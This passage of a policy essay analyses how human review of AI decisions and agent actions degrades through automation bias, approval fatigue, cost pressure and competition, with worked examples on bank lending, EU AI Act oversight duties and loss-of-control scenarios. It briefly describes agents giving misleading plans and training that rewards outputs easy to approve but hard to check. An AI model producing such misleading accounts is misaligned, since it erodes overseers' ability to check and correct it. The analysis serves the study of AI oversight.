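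Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it does better than people, rather than automation bias. The tasks were artificial and paid only a few euros, so real recruiters might behave differently. An inspector who saw people reject nearly half of an AI's clear recommendations would probably think oversight was working well, but in this experiment it did not stop the discrimination.

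Evidence from courts and police forces is similarly mixed. American judges regularly override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, which increases detention, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police officers using live facial recognition instead trusted the system too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In the most encouraging case Green reports, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors.

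An override rate is therefore a poor measure of influence unless someone also checks which overrides were right. European data-protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner have nevertheless warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. Green thinks this is the wrong remedy, and that an agency that expects to override a tool constantly should improve the tool or stop using it.

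### Approving the actions of an AI agent

The clerk reviews one finished result, but a person who supervises an AI agent may have to judge dozens of steps while the agent is still working. The supervisor is often also the person who wants the job done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this work damages the abilities it requires.

After approving enough harmless requests from an agent, users stop reading them, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The record of what the agent did also grows faster than anyone can read it. Experienced programmers cope by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests. These shortcuts are usually reasonable, but they fail when the plan is misleading or the tests leave something out.

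Skill loss takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operator practices, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, and add that people who learn a job while using an agent may never acquire the skills. Decades of research on automation support the general mechanism. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on early studies and on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

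Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired reviewers could make AI agents worse, though they have not measured this effect. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and simple-looking plans. The next version's work is then easier to approve even though it is harder to check.

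Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. New users switched to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so the rise in automatic approval may not simply be approval fatigue. Anthropic interprets it as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

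In effect, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Whether they lost influence depends on what they missed, which interruption rates don't measure. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they were contributing something. But on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, so human influence on those tasks depends partly on which questions the agent asks. Programmers also have an advantage over most reviewers, because faulty code often fails visibly soon after it runs, whereas a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

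### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Better working conditions might restore a reviewer's lost influence, but that influence can make decisions worse. Suppose the bank's model decides 950 of every 1,000 applications correctly, while the clerk working alone would decide 850 correctly. If she replaces its answer with her own whenever they disagree, the final decisions are the ones she would have made alone, and 100 more of them are wrong than if she had accepted all of the model's answers without reading them.

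Review improves accuracy only when the clerk corrects more errors than she introduces. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *w* the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. Her review helps if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *wa*.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 files and gets 95% of them right. A clerk who catches 60% of its errors repairs 30 files, so her review does more harm than good if she spoils more than 30 of the 950 correct ones, or about 3%. If a new version of the model gets 99% right, she repairs six files, and her review does net harm if she spoils more than six of the 990 correct ones, or about 0.6%. The share of correct decisions she can wrongly overturn before doing net harm is then about one-fifth of what it was.

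As a model becomes more accurate, even a perfect reviewer has fewer decisions to correct. She would overturn 50 decisions in 1,000 if the model were 95% accurate, and only ten if it were 99% accurate. A real clerk who cannot tell which ten are wrong does best by accepting the model's answer every time. She would defer to the model even if she had no bias towards it, and training her to be sceptical would help only if it also made her better at telling good results from bad ones. Green points out that judging a prediction is often harder than making one, so employers are asking people who predict less well than the machine to do a harder task than their old one.

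Something similar may already be happening with agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fatigue could explain some of the fall in interventions, but the agent may also have needed less help because it had improved.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on its decisions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AI's suggestions were right in about 91% of readings. Clinicians without specialist training were right in only 79% of readings alone, but in 95.5% with the AI. This was possible because they and the AI made different mistakes, and the screen showed how much confidence each suggestion deserved. The benefit is likely to shrink as AI improves on the cases that people find easy. *Auditor models to suppress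 poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a computer simulation of people working with machine-learning tools, partly supports this. Hiding the tool's weaker predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the tool, but showing every prediction worked best when the tool was more accurate.

A firm could keep its reviewers alert by giving them a worse AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which recruiters with lower-quality AI put in more effort, spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The more experienced recruiters in this group also learned to work better with the tool. This is a problem for anyone who wants human judgement to last, because employers have few reasons to buy a worse tool and developers are trying to build better ones.

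The argument for deference also depends on agreement about what counts as right. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the generic models were right about 91 to 92% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, partly because the generic models could use gender and nationality. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, whichever kind they had. A reviewer who refused to discriminate would have served the purpose of the law but looked less accurate on the measure that decided her pay. Accuracy measures how well a bank's model predicts repayment, but somebody still has to decide whether predicted repayment should settle who gets a loan. A clerk reviewing a single file is badly placed to decide that, and the bank will see less reason to ask her as the model improves.

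Rare disasters are another reason to keep a reviewer whose average record is worse than the machine's. If one error in 10,000 could ruin the bank, catching it might be worth many small mistakes by the reviewer. But Mitchell and colleagues expect automation to leave people least prepared for these cases, because such cases are unusual and require deep familiarity with the work.

### What makes reviewers more effective

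Warnings are the easiest remedy and seem to be among the weakest. Green reports that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, though training reduces some aspects of it. Wang and colleagues had shown their clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely. They interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. These findings are discouraging for Article 14, which relies on overseers staying aware of the bias.

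Reminding people of their responsibility does not seem to help much either. In a hiring study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing that the user was responsible for the final choice made no difference, but breaking the AI's rating into several factors instead of showing one overall score did help. But more information about the AI is not always better. In a randomised survey of American hospital clinicians, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), systematically biased AI made diagnoses less accurate, and images meant to explain its reasoning did not undo the harm. Green found the same pattern in other fields, where explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

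Requiring reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's has better support. Green and Mitchell et al. both cite experiments in which this kind of forced effort improved people's use of AI. It guards directly against anchoring but does not remove the problem. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each image before seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think first, and the bank gives up much of the time it hoped to save.

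Another approach is to hide the AI's advice where it is most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would have cut automation bias among their clinicians by 41.7%, but they did not test it with people. They assumed that clinicians without advice would give the same diagnosis as in the unaided round, which may not be true once doctors are used to having help.

To counter skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. These proposals are plausible and draw on research into fatigue and automation, but the paper does not test them. This is common in the field. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* mapped published reviews of the subject and found that they generally recommended remedies without comparing their effectiveness, although individual experiments do exist.

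Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing overseers with planted errors, as the bank could do with its clerk. An overseer who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. This is the most direct check on whether a reviewer is paying attention, and it works even if she believes she is. But employers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The bank would also need to include correct files in the test, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

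Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that users have time to adapt before the agents change again. These arguments don't rule out adaptation, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which could be an early sign of it.

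### Whether regulators can test for effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, so a regulator eventually has to decide whether a particular reviewer is effective. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that the regulator cannot tell this from the output. If the model is right, an attentive clerk and an inattentive one sign the same decision. The regulator can see evidence of procedure, such as a training certificate or the name of the person responsible, but neither shows whether that person would catch a mistake.

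*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, but a firm could pass even if its reviewers caught no faulty outputs. The auditor can instead run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right ones.

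Experiments measure what the law requires, but they need money and people trained in psychology or related fields. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a system update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They worry that without concrete standards, small firms will not know whether they comply, and that almost any arrangement could be defended afterwards as the best available.

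A regulator who wants to punish a firm for automation bias has a harder task. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that one bad decision proves very little, because a reviewer can make a mistake for many reasons. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and psychologists normally do it by experiment. Repeating the bank's review process under controlled conditions after a complaint would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewers' instructions and the time stamps on their decisions. If a clerk approved 200 refusals at four-second intervals, an expert could learn a good deal about the quality of the review without an experiment.

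It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. Article 14 requires the provider, which controls the screen design and the instructions, to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. But the deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and working environment, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both should have to take effective measures, and that a notice warning reviewers about the bias should not be enough. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty can change as the evidence does.

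The main difficulty is that many decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has failed the provider's standard. But with such small numbers the employer may reasonably think the selection was fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the provider's percentage. An overseer who let the result stand may have shown either automation bias or good judgement.

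In lending, the bank can see whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. A tester could plant clear mistakes, such as an income the model had read with a digit missing, and count how many the clerk corrected. But this test could not easily measure her judgement in borderline cases, where human discretion is supposed to matter most.

A useful test seems possible, at least for routine errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first judgement, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A bank could do the same with a sample of files whose correct answers it knew. It would have to plant many of the errors, because a model that is 99% accurate makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 files, too few to measure one clerk's performance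 reliably. The bank would also have to retest the clerk after she had spent a year agreeing with the model.

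## How competition affects the quality of review

A bank that must have people review its AI's decisions can hire enough staff to examine every file, or hire far fewer and have them approve whatever the model recommends. Both arrangements put a human signature on each decision. The second is much cheaper and faster, so a bank that chooses it can undercut one that reviews properly, which may then decide it can't afford to keep examining every file.

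### What proper review costs

Real review makes financial sense for a firm only if

*C* < *L* + *pF*.

Here *C* is the extra cost of real review over nominal oversight, and *L* is the loss that real review prevents for the firm. *p* is the chance that a regulator or court catches nominal oversight, and *F* is the penalty if it does.

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to review each one. At six minutes per decision, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, so the bank needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days. At ten seconds per decision, it needs about four.

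| Decisions a day | Reviewers at six minutes each | Reviewers at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 125 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,250 | 35 |

If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the 121 extra reviewers cost about €7.3 million, or €2.90 per decision over 250 working days. Suppose the model is 99% accurate, and that proper review catches 60% of its mistakes while a ten-second glance catches none. Proper review then corrects 15,000 mistakes a year, and pays for itself if each mistake would have cost the bank more than about €480. If the model is 99.9% accurate, proper review corrects only 1,500 mistakes a year, and each would have to cost more than about €4,800.

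The bank counts only its own losses. A wrongful refusal might lose the bank €200 in profit and lose the applicant a house. At €200 per mistake, with the 99% accurate model, the bank avoids €3 million a year in losses, so the expected penalty has to make up the other €4.3 million. If the bank has a 5% chance of getting caught each year, the fine must exceed €85 million. The AI Act caps fines on large firms for breaching its oversight duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bank could be fined €85 million only if its turnover exceeded about €2.8 billion. If the chance of getting caught were 20%, a fine of about €21 million would be enough.

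If the volume of decisions rises tenfold, a bank that keeps its 125 reviewers gives them 36 seconds per decision. If it employs 1,250 instead, the cost per decision stays the same, but the gap that penalties must cover grows from €4.3 million to €43 million. The maximum legal penalty grows only with turnover, which may rise much less than the number of decisions once AI makes small decisions cheap.

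*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a human approve each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of decisions is high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". It adds that the volume compounds with the number of AI agents, and that saturation can begin long before a failure reveals it.

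The four reviewers could instead spend six minutes on each of 320 decisions. A random sample of that size would contain only about three mistakes, but if the bank could pick out the files most likely to be wrong, its reviewers would probably correct more mistakes than by glancing at all 10,000. A law that requires a human to look at every decision rules this out, and may therefore lead to worse review than a less demanding law. However, reviewing only 320 decisions would leave most applicants with no human review.

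Rivals affect the inequality indirectly, by changing its terms. If they answer customers in seconds, a slower bank loses business, which adds to *C*. If they all practise nominal oversight, an inspector may come to see it as normal, which lowers *p*. If they pass on their savings as cheaper loans, the careful bank has less profit to pay its reviewers with.

### A model in which people can check less and less

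*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this choice to a whole economy. In its model, a firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than a human wage. The firm can afford to verify the result only if verification costs less than the most it is willing to pay for safety. Some tasks may be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these the "runaway risk zone", because firms still have a reason to automate them.

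They write the cost of verifying a task as

*c* = *wt*/*S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and *S* is the experts' accumulated experience. More computing power makes automation cheaper but does not directly lower this cost. Experience wears off at a constant rate, and people can replace it only by doing the work or practising it in simulations. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much. More tasks then exceed the budget, even if no law has changed and no individual reviewer has become careless.

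Catalini and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is "dynamically unstable". In their model, experience settles at a stable level for any fixed amount of human work and practice, so a small disturbance would not cause a collapse. But that level keeps falling because AI keeps taking over more of the work. Reviewers may also speed this up, since their corrections are good training data for the systems that replace them. An expert who withheld corrections would lose wages, and other experts would supply the data anyway.

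Some evidence supports the assumption that automation deprives future experts of practice. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. But this figure measures employment and doesn't show whether the remaining workers become worse reviewers.

The formula for verification costs is more doubtful. It counts the expert's wage for the whole time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that somebody remains liable for the result. This works for a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail, but it works less well for the bank. A loan may also take years to default, but a clerk can find a misread income in six minutes. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is easy to check without knowing how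 the AI reached its answer.

In Catalini and colleagues' account, the effect of experience also depends on wages. The core model holds wages fixed, so more experience always makes verification cheaper. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so verification becomes more expensive as they gain experience. Training many more experts might hold their pay down, but Catalini and colleagues do not estimate either effect.

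The core model also takes the verification budget as given. Another extension, sketched without a full formal treatment, lets firms choose the budget that minimises their costs, much as in the inequality above. A firm then spends more on verification if it faces more liability or deploys more agents, and less if its AI more reliably does what people intend. If nobody makes it pay for unverified failures, it spends as little as it can. In this model, a firm with more agents spends more because it has more to lose, but this depends on liability growing with the amount of unverified work, which a capped fine does not ensure.

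A firm might avoid the expense of human reviewers by having a second AI check the first. Catalini and colleagues assume that the two systems would share many blind spots, so that more work would appear verified while alignment got worse. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 language models that supports part of this assumption. When two models were both wrong on one task, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model can still catch a mistake if it answers correctly or makes a different mistake, so the size of the problem depends on the systems and the task.

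Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep expert review where failures are expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to deploy AI without it where harms are diffuse. The harm from gradual loss of control is extremely diffuse. Even a firm that would lose money from its AI's mistakes would have no financial reason to ask whether it was delegating too much.

### How large contract penalties can be

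Penalties can come from clients as well as regulators. Bauer models a firm that sells work produced with AI, such as radiology reports, and promises that its staff can step in when the AI fails. Neither clients nor regulators can tell from the finished work whether the staff have this ability. The firm can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay clients when the work fails, since a firm without capable staff would have to pay more often.

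Each payment must exceed the client's loss, because the client will sometimes be unable to prove the failure. Suppose a client could normally prove 85% of failures, but this proportion falls by 40%, to 51%, because the AI that checks the work shares the errors of the AI that produced it. Each payment must then be about twice the loss to make up for the failures the client can't prove.

The firm needs enough capital or insurance to make such payments, and courts must be willing to enforce them. Under English law, a court can enforce a payment larger than the loss unless the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer asks what would happen if courts accepted that maintaining human oversight is such an interest.

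He argues that the law could reinforce whatever people expect of it. If firms and clients expect courts to award only compensation, clients can't tell from a contract which firms have capable staff. They then won't pay extra for capable staff, firms stop maintaining them, and courts find no interest to protect. If they instead expect courts to enforce payments larger than compensation, clients can use the contracts to tell firms apart, which gives courts a reason to enforce them.

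With Bauer's figures for England, expected payments above 1.77 times the loss rise towards four times the loss, while those below it fall back to plain compensation. If a shortage of insurance limits firms to paying 1.5 times the loss for three rounds of adjustment, expectations fall below that threshold and do not recover when insurance returns. They do recover if the shortage lasts one round. The example refers to insurers' introduction of exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

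Bauer chose these figures from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from a sample of contracts, and other reasonable choices would put the dividing line anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. The main assumption, that courts would recognise the upkeep of human capability as a legitimate interest, is even weaker. Bauer knows of no court that has done so, and one decision rejecting it would remove the more generous outcome in that country. A computer has checked part of the proof, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Firms could also avoid the penalty rule by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment.

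The model deals with contract payments and does not limit regulators' fines. It is also of little use to the bank's rejected applicants, who cannot negotiate such a clause. It is most relevant where a business or hospital buys AI-assisted work and can insist on terms.

Some changes in the law will make failures easier for clients and regulators to prove. Once the EU's postponed duties apply, high-risk systems must generate logs automatically, and providers and deployers must keep them for at least six months. These logs could supply the time stamps that expert witnesses would need to identify hurried reviews. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

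### When trading partners avoid firms with human reviewers

A firm that reviews properly may also lose business because its trading partners want faster answers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, includes a story about how this could spread. In the story, companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Almost every company eventually automates completely or shuts down.

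Suppose an order passes through ten firms and each takes six minutes to review it, for a total of an hour. If nine firms drop their reviewers, the tenth causes nearly all the remaining delay, and the others have a reason to replace that firm. Human review therefore puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as its partners stop doing it, even if the firm's own wages and workload stay the same.

The surviving companies form what Critch and Russell call a "production web", which can run without input from companies outside it. At first the web supplies people with cheap, impressive products. Auditors learn little because the companies keep few records that people can read, and even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Once the companies no longer need people as producers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect them.

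This is a scenario rather than a forecast based on data, and it assumes that speed matters more than anything else in business. That is probably true in some markets, such as automated securities trading. But a hospital buying scanners or a city commissioning a bridge can wait six minutes, and may care more about who will pay if something goes wrong. The argument is strongest for frequent, standardised transactions, where AI agents could do both the buying and the selling.

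Kulveit and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that oversight mandates can last. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because such rules often sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the greater the incentive to circumvent them. Firms may delegate authority to AI when that violates the spirit, or even the letter, of the law. In the inequality, better AI increases the speed and savings that a firm gives up by reviewing and reduces the number of mistakes that review prevents, so the expected penalty has to keep rising to preserve the same quality of review.

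A rule can work even when people have a strong incentive to evade it. Most workers would gain from hiding their wages from the tax authorities, but few can do so where employers report them. An oversight duty would be similarly hard to evade if regulators could cheaply detect nominal oversight. Kulveit and colleagues think stopgaps may be important steps towards more lasting solutions, so a mandate that worked for only ten years could still be worthwhile.

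### What financial firms and supervisors report

Finance is a useful test because its firms compete hard and supervisors watch them closely. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers about obstacles to adopting AI. Participants thought that AI agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop. Several said that they usually validate a model by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, and that this would be unsustainable as agents spread. Some wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems.

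These firms pay for the reviewers, so they have a financial interest in describing review as impractical. But they also reported that their risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its introduction. They said one possible reason was a wish to show comprehensively that they met supervisors' expectations. Possible penalties therefore seem to influence these firms, although caution before a system's launch does not ensure careful review once it is running.

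The Bank of England also runs a consortium on AI whose members come from banks, technology companies and universities. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February note that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with markets. Members also thought that pressure to adopt AI quickly might make it hard for smaller firms to develop proper governance and skills. The inequality suggests that small firms would have less money for reviewers, and on the members' account they might also lack the time to learn how to use them.

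Other members doubted that moving first matters as much in finance as in technology. They thought a financial firm's returns depend more on access to data, and good management of it, than on how quickly the firm deploys AI. If they are right, these firms can be more careful than those in Critch and Russell's scenario. At the consortium's June meeting, the Bank of England recorded the view that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but this may not be practical everywhere. Members suggested more wargaming, in which firms simulate failures to see how their systems respond.

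International bodies are also moving away from a single standard of human review. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation. The report lists 12 practices, one of which is to match human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. It also names a better competitive position as one reason financial firms adopt AI, and notes that banks remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the report as a response to the limits of human review at scale. If banks use AI to monitor AI, they will need to check whether the monitoring system makes the same errors as the system it monitors.

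The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervisors in May. It covers AI agents and is not binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). According to a software vendor's guide, ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, the toolkit distinguishes four levels of oversight, from a human in control to a human out of the loop, and expects supervisors to determine which level applies to a firm's system. Four people who approve 10,000 decisions a day are at best on the loop, even if the bank's policy describes closer oversight. Supervisors could expose such nominal oversight if they looked at how reviewers spent their time instead of relying on the firm's own description.

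The FSB's practices and IOSCO's toolkit create no new legal duties for firms, so they don't directly raise the penalty for poor review. Supervisors may still draw on them when judging a firm under existing rules. The FSB warns that avoiding AI also has risks, since a bank without it may be worse at detecting fraud. A supervisor who demanded slow human approval of every blocked payment could therefore make customers less safe.

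### Rules that bind every rival

The best reply to these worries is that a law can remove the competitive disadvantage of review by requiring it of every bank. If all banks must spend €2.90 per decision on review, they can all pass the cost on to borrowers, and none loses customers to a rival that skips it. Competition is then a reason for a mandate, since a bank that chose to review properly might not survive if it were the only one doing so.

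Rival banks must actually follow the rule. If one bank secretly switched to ten-second reviews while the others kept paying for proper ones, it would save €7.3 million a year. Every bank has this incentive to cheat, and the incentive is stronger if it suspects that others already do. Catalini and colleagues find a similar problem even without cheating. One firm's work on verification produces tools and knowledge that help the others, so each firm does less of it than would be best for all of them.

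Inspectors could use simple arithmetic to detect the cheapest form of cheating, which is to employ too few reviewers. Dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of decisions would show that four people had not spent six minutes on each of 10,000 files. If the law set a minimum review time or number of staff, this check would be enough to prove a violation. The bank could still employ 125 inattentive reviewers, but it would save no money by doing so. Reviewers might still defer too readily to the model, as the experiments on automation bias show, but their employer would have less reason to encourage it.

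A fixed minimum review time is a poor fit when some files need 30 seconds and others an hour, and a rule written for today's systems could waste a great deal of skilled reviewers' time on future ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests more flexible measures, such as auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system and requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. It also recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of reviewers whose employers measure them by how many files they complete. Firms will be more willing to pay for such measures if their rivals must do the same.

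Liability and customer demand could reward proper review without detailed rules. Catalini and colleagues expect that if firms had to pay for their agents' failures, they would compete to offer results they could guarantee. Good reviewers would then help a firm win business. But offering such guarantees requires a large balance sheet, so a few big firms might do most of the trustworthy work. And if customers cannot tell proper review from nominal oversight, cheap unverified work can drive out properly reviewed work. For example, most borrowers compare interest rates, but few would know how to compare the quality of two banks' reviews.

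Airlines show that an industry can keep an expensive human check for decades. Automatic systems do much of the flying on a typical flight, but regulators still require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 a study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this is as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

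Several features of flying make the rule easier to keep than a rule for loan reviews. A second pilot does not slow the aircraft down, and the passengers share the cost. Crashes are public, investigators usually establish why they happened, and the pilots risk their own lives. Airlines also regularly use simulators to test pilots on rare failures they might never meet in ordinary work. The bank's reviewer, by contrast, delays every decision, and her mistakes mostly harm strangers who may never find out about them.

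Over a longer period, airlines have also removed people from the cockpit. Long-distance crews once included a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but better equipment made each unnecessary. In 1981 an American presidential task force found that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without an engineer. Regulators kept the two pilots because nobody had shown that fewer would be as safe. If the same standard applied to the bank, its reviewers would stay only until the bank could show that its decisions were as good without them. That standard is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it would not keep people in charge of lending.

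### Rivals in other countries

The AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to foreign deployers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A foreign lender that scores German households therefore has the same oversight duty as a German bank. But German inspectors would find it harder to see how the foreign lender's reviewers spend their time, so it might still face a smaller expected penalty.

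A national law cannot protect an exporter in the same way. If the heating company with seven AI agents sold boilers in Brazil, it would compete with firms that have no duty to review anything. Reviewing its job applications would cost too little to affect its prices, but the company would be at a much greater disadvantage if the law also required people to approve its purchasing, pricing and investment decisions. These decisions matter more for gradual loss of control, so the most useful mandates may be the hardest for one country to maintain alone.

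Firms that operate in several countries already complain that the rules differ. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables compared the UK's approach with American guidance on model risk and the EU AI Act, and reported that the differences raised their costs and prevented them from using the same AI across borders. Several asked the Bank to encourage convergence. In its response to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, praised the FSB's efforts towards a consistent global approach (GFMA, 2026). Common rules would help to equalise the cost of review, but governments could equalise it at a low level as easily as at a high one, and firms would save money at the low level.

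Rivalry between governments may be harder to manage than rivalry between firms. Catalini and colleagues model a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and they assume that making AI safer slows the growth of capability. In their model, each country cuts safety to the minimum, even though both would prefer that neither did.

This result depends heavily on the formula's omission of the losses a country suffers when its own AI fails. Because of that omission, even a country with no rival would have a reason to cut safety. Real governments suffer losses when an automated benefits system collapses or a military system attacks the wrong target. Including these losses would give governments a reason to keep some human review, though they might still keep less than they would without a rival. The formula also describes the safety of AI systems in general, whereas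 human review may slow some uses of AI a great deal and others hardly at all.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, if some countries give up economic gains to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. The careful countries would then have less power to persuade others to adopt their rules. A government with a large market could require proper review as a condition of access, much as countries set safety conditions for foreign airliners. This would give it some influence over firms that want to sell there, but very little over a rival's army or over factories that produce only for their own country.

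## Whether reviewing each decision limits total delegation

Even if lawmakers removed every competitive reason for poor review and a person properly examined each decision the law covers, banks could still leave most of their judgement to AI. Whether they did would depend on the combined effect of all the decisions.

### Adding up human influence

One way to make this precise is to treat human influence, *I*, as a sum over all the functions of a firm, a ministry or a society:

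*I* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Each *w* is the weight of a function, or how much it matters to the whole, and the weights add up to 1. Each *p* is the chance that human judgement changes the outcome of a decision in that function from what AI alone would have produced. A function that people carry out without AI has a *p* of 1. Aggregate delegation is 1 − *I*.

Suppose a firm has ten equally important functions, each with a weight of 0.1. AI agents propose every decision and a manager signs it. In the first year, managers change 40% of the proposals, so human influence is 10 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.40. A few years later, the agents have improved and managers, now used to agreeing, change only 2% of the proposals. Human influence has fallen to 0.02, although a manager still signs every decision. The firm has broken no rule, since laws such as the AI Act set no minimum for how often overseers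 must step in.

Functions rarely carry equal weight, and the weights can matter more than how many functions are reviewed. Suppose strategy has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine functions 0.05 each. If managers still change 40% of strategy decisions but only 2% of the rest, human influence is about 0.23. If those rates are reversed, it is about 0.19. A mandate that kept review effective in nine functions out of ten could therefore preserve less influence than one that protected only strategy, which the AI Act does not list as a high-risk use.

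There is no agreed way to set the formula's weights, and the sum treats functions as separate even though an agent that sets prices also affects what the planning agent recommends. A low *p* is also ambiguous, because agents that have learned what the managers want need less correction, and the managers' wishes may still determine the outcome.

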